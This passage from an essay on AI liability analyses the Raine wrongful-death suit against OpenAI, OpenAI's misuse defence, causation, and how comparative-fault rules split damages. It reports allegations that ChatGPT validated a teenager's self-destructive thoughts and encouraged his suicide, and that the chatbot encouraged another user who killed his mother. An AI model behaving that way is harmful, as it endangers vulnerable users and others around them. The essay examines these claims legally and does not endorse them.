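Adam Raine died by suicide in 2025, aged 16. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in San Francisco for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts and encouraged him to take his own life. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI had the technology to cut off conversations about self-harm but used it only to block requests for copyrighted material. The complaint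 also alleges that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o to about a week to launch it a day before Google presented a rival.

No court has decided whether these allegations are true, but OpenAI has conceded a point similar to one of them. The day the Raines sued, it wrote in a post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long conversations.

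OpenAI denies responsibility. In its reply to the court, quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it argued that, to the extent that the death had any "cause", Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had caused or contributed to it. It pointed to its terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's consent and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm. It also said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

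A use can be unauthorised and still foreseeable. The company decides what is unauthorised when it writes its terms, but foreseeability depends on what a careful company would have expected, and it is easy to foresee that teenagers will use a popular chatbot without asking their parents. American courts usually accept misuse as a defence to a product liability claim only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it, and the Commission makes a similar distinction in its draft guidance. A user's breach of the terms is therefore weak evidence for the defence by itself, though a jury might still consider it when dividing fault.

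None of this is misuse as most AI risk taxonomies define it. Someone classifying the case for a database who read only OpenAI's reply might still label it "misuse", which would put a dispute about a malfunction in the same category as deepfake fraud.

The main causal question is whether Adam's choice was independent of the product. Hart and Honoré gave voluntary acts special status, and courts have traditionally treated suicide, with exceptions, as breaking the chain of causation. The Raines argue that the conversations with ChatGPT influenced the choice itself. If they can prove this, his act is a result of the chatbot's failure rather than a separate cause that displaces it.

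Each side also has a natural comparison of the sort Hesslow described. OpenAI, which had claimed over 700 million weekly users by August 2025, can ask why this happened to one user and not to the others, which directs attention to his circumstances. His parents can ask why it happened with this chatbot and not with one that ended such conversations, which directs attention to the design. Both questions are fair, and their answers don't conflict.

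In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) joined the Raines' case with eleven others and stayed all twelve until a coordinating judge could take over. OpenAI supported this, but the Raines opposed it. The lawyers who asked for coordination argued that the cases involve the same product, defendants and probably defences, whatever the differences between the users. In August a new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The court has apparently not yet ruled on the misuse defence.

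At least one of the twelve cases will test the defence differently. First County Bank is suing for the estate of a woman whose son killed her and then took his own life, after conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him. Like Benavides Leon, she was a bystander, and she had not agreed to the terms her son may have broken.

### Causes and people missing from the percentages

Comparative fault describes harms with several causes better than a single category does, because a jury can name more than one cause. Lawyers for each side also have strong reasons to challenge the other's account, and they can demand internal documents that no journalist would see. If OpenAI did shorten its testing to stay ahead of Google, a lawsuit is probably the most likely way for the public to find out.

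Whether the jury hears such evidence depends on the legal claim. Strict liability for a defective product concerns the product, not how reasonably the manufacturer behaved. Tesla relied on this distinction when it objected to the jury hearing about its handling of crash data. In a strict liability claim, an unsafe chatbot is equally defective whether its maker rushed or made an honest mistake. Haste matters in a negligence claim and for punitive damages, which in Florida require something close to a reckless disregard for human life.

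The percentages also have to add up to 100 among the people the jury may consider. McGee was still one of them, although he had settled and was no longer a defendant. Tesla therefore had reason to try to increase his share, and he had no reason to spend money resisting it. The jury could not assign a share to other possible contributors, such as NHTSA, even though Tesla defended the limits of its automatic braking partly by saying that they followed the agency's recommendations.

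The retailer case shows how these rules affect the victims. Suppose the customers lose $1 million and a jury assigns 60 per cent of the fault to the fraudster, 30 per cent to the retailer and 10 per cent to the model's developer. The police never find the fraudster.

| Rule | Retailer pays | Model developer pays | Customers receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each party pays only its own share | $300,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
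| Any party at fault can be made to pay everything | up to $1 million | up to $1 million | $1 million |
| The jury leaves the fraudster out and keeps the other two in proportion | $750,000 | $250,000 | $1 million |
| The fraudster's deliberate act excuses the others | nothing | nothing | nothing |

All four rules have precedents. Some courts refuse to divide fault by percentage between a deliberate wrongdoer and a careless party, because the careless party's only fault was failing to guard against the wrongdoer. That reasoning fits the retailer's case, since it left its agent open to a kind of attack the industry expected.

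The rival bears no share of the liability under any of these rules, because it launched a lawful product and owed the retailer's customers no duty to wait. A jury might hear that the launch was the retailer's motive for cutting its testing, and might blame the retailer more because of that motive, but competitive pressure would not appear in the judgment as a cause.

Most disputes end without anyone assigning percentages of fault. Uber settled with members of the pedestrian's family soon after the Tempe crash, so no jury divided the fault among the operator, the company and the state. Companies are also more likely to settle cases in which internal documents would embarrass them. Anyone who uses verdicts to estimate how often haste contributes to AI harms will therefore miss many of the cases where it did.
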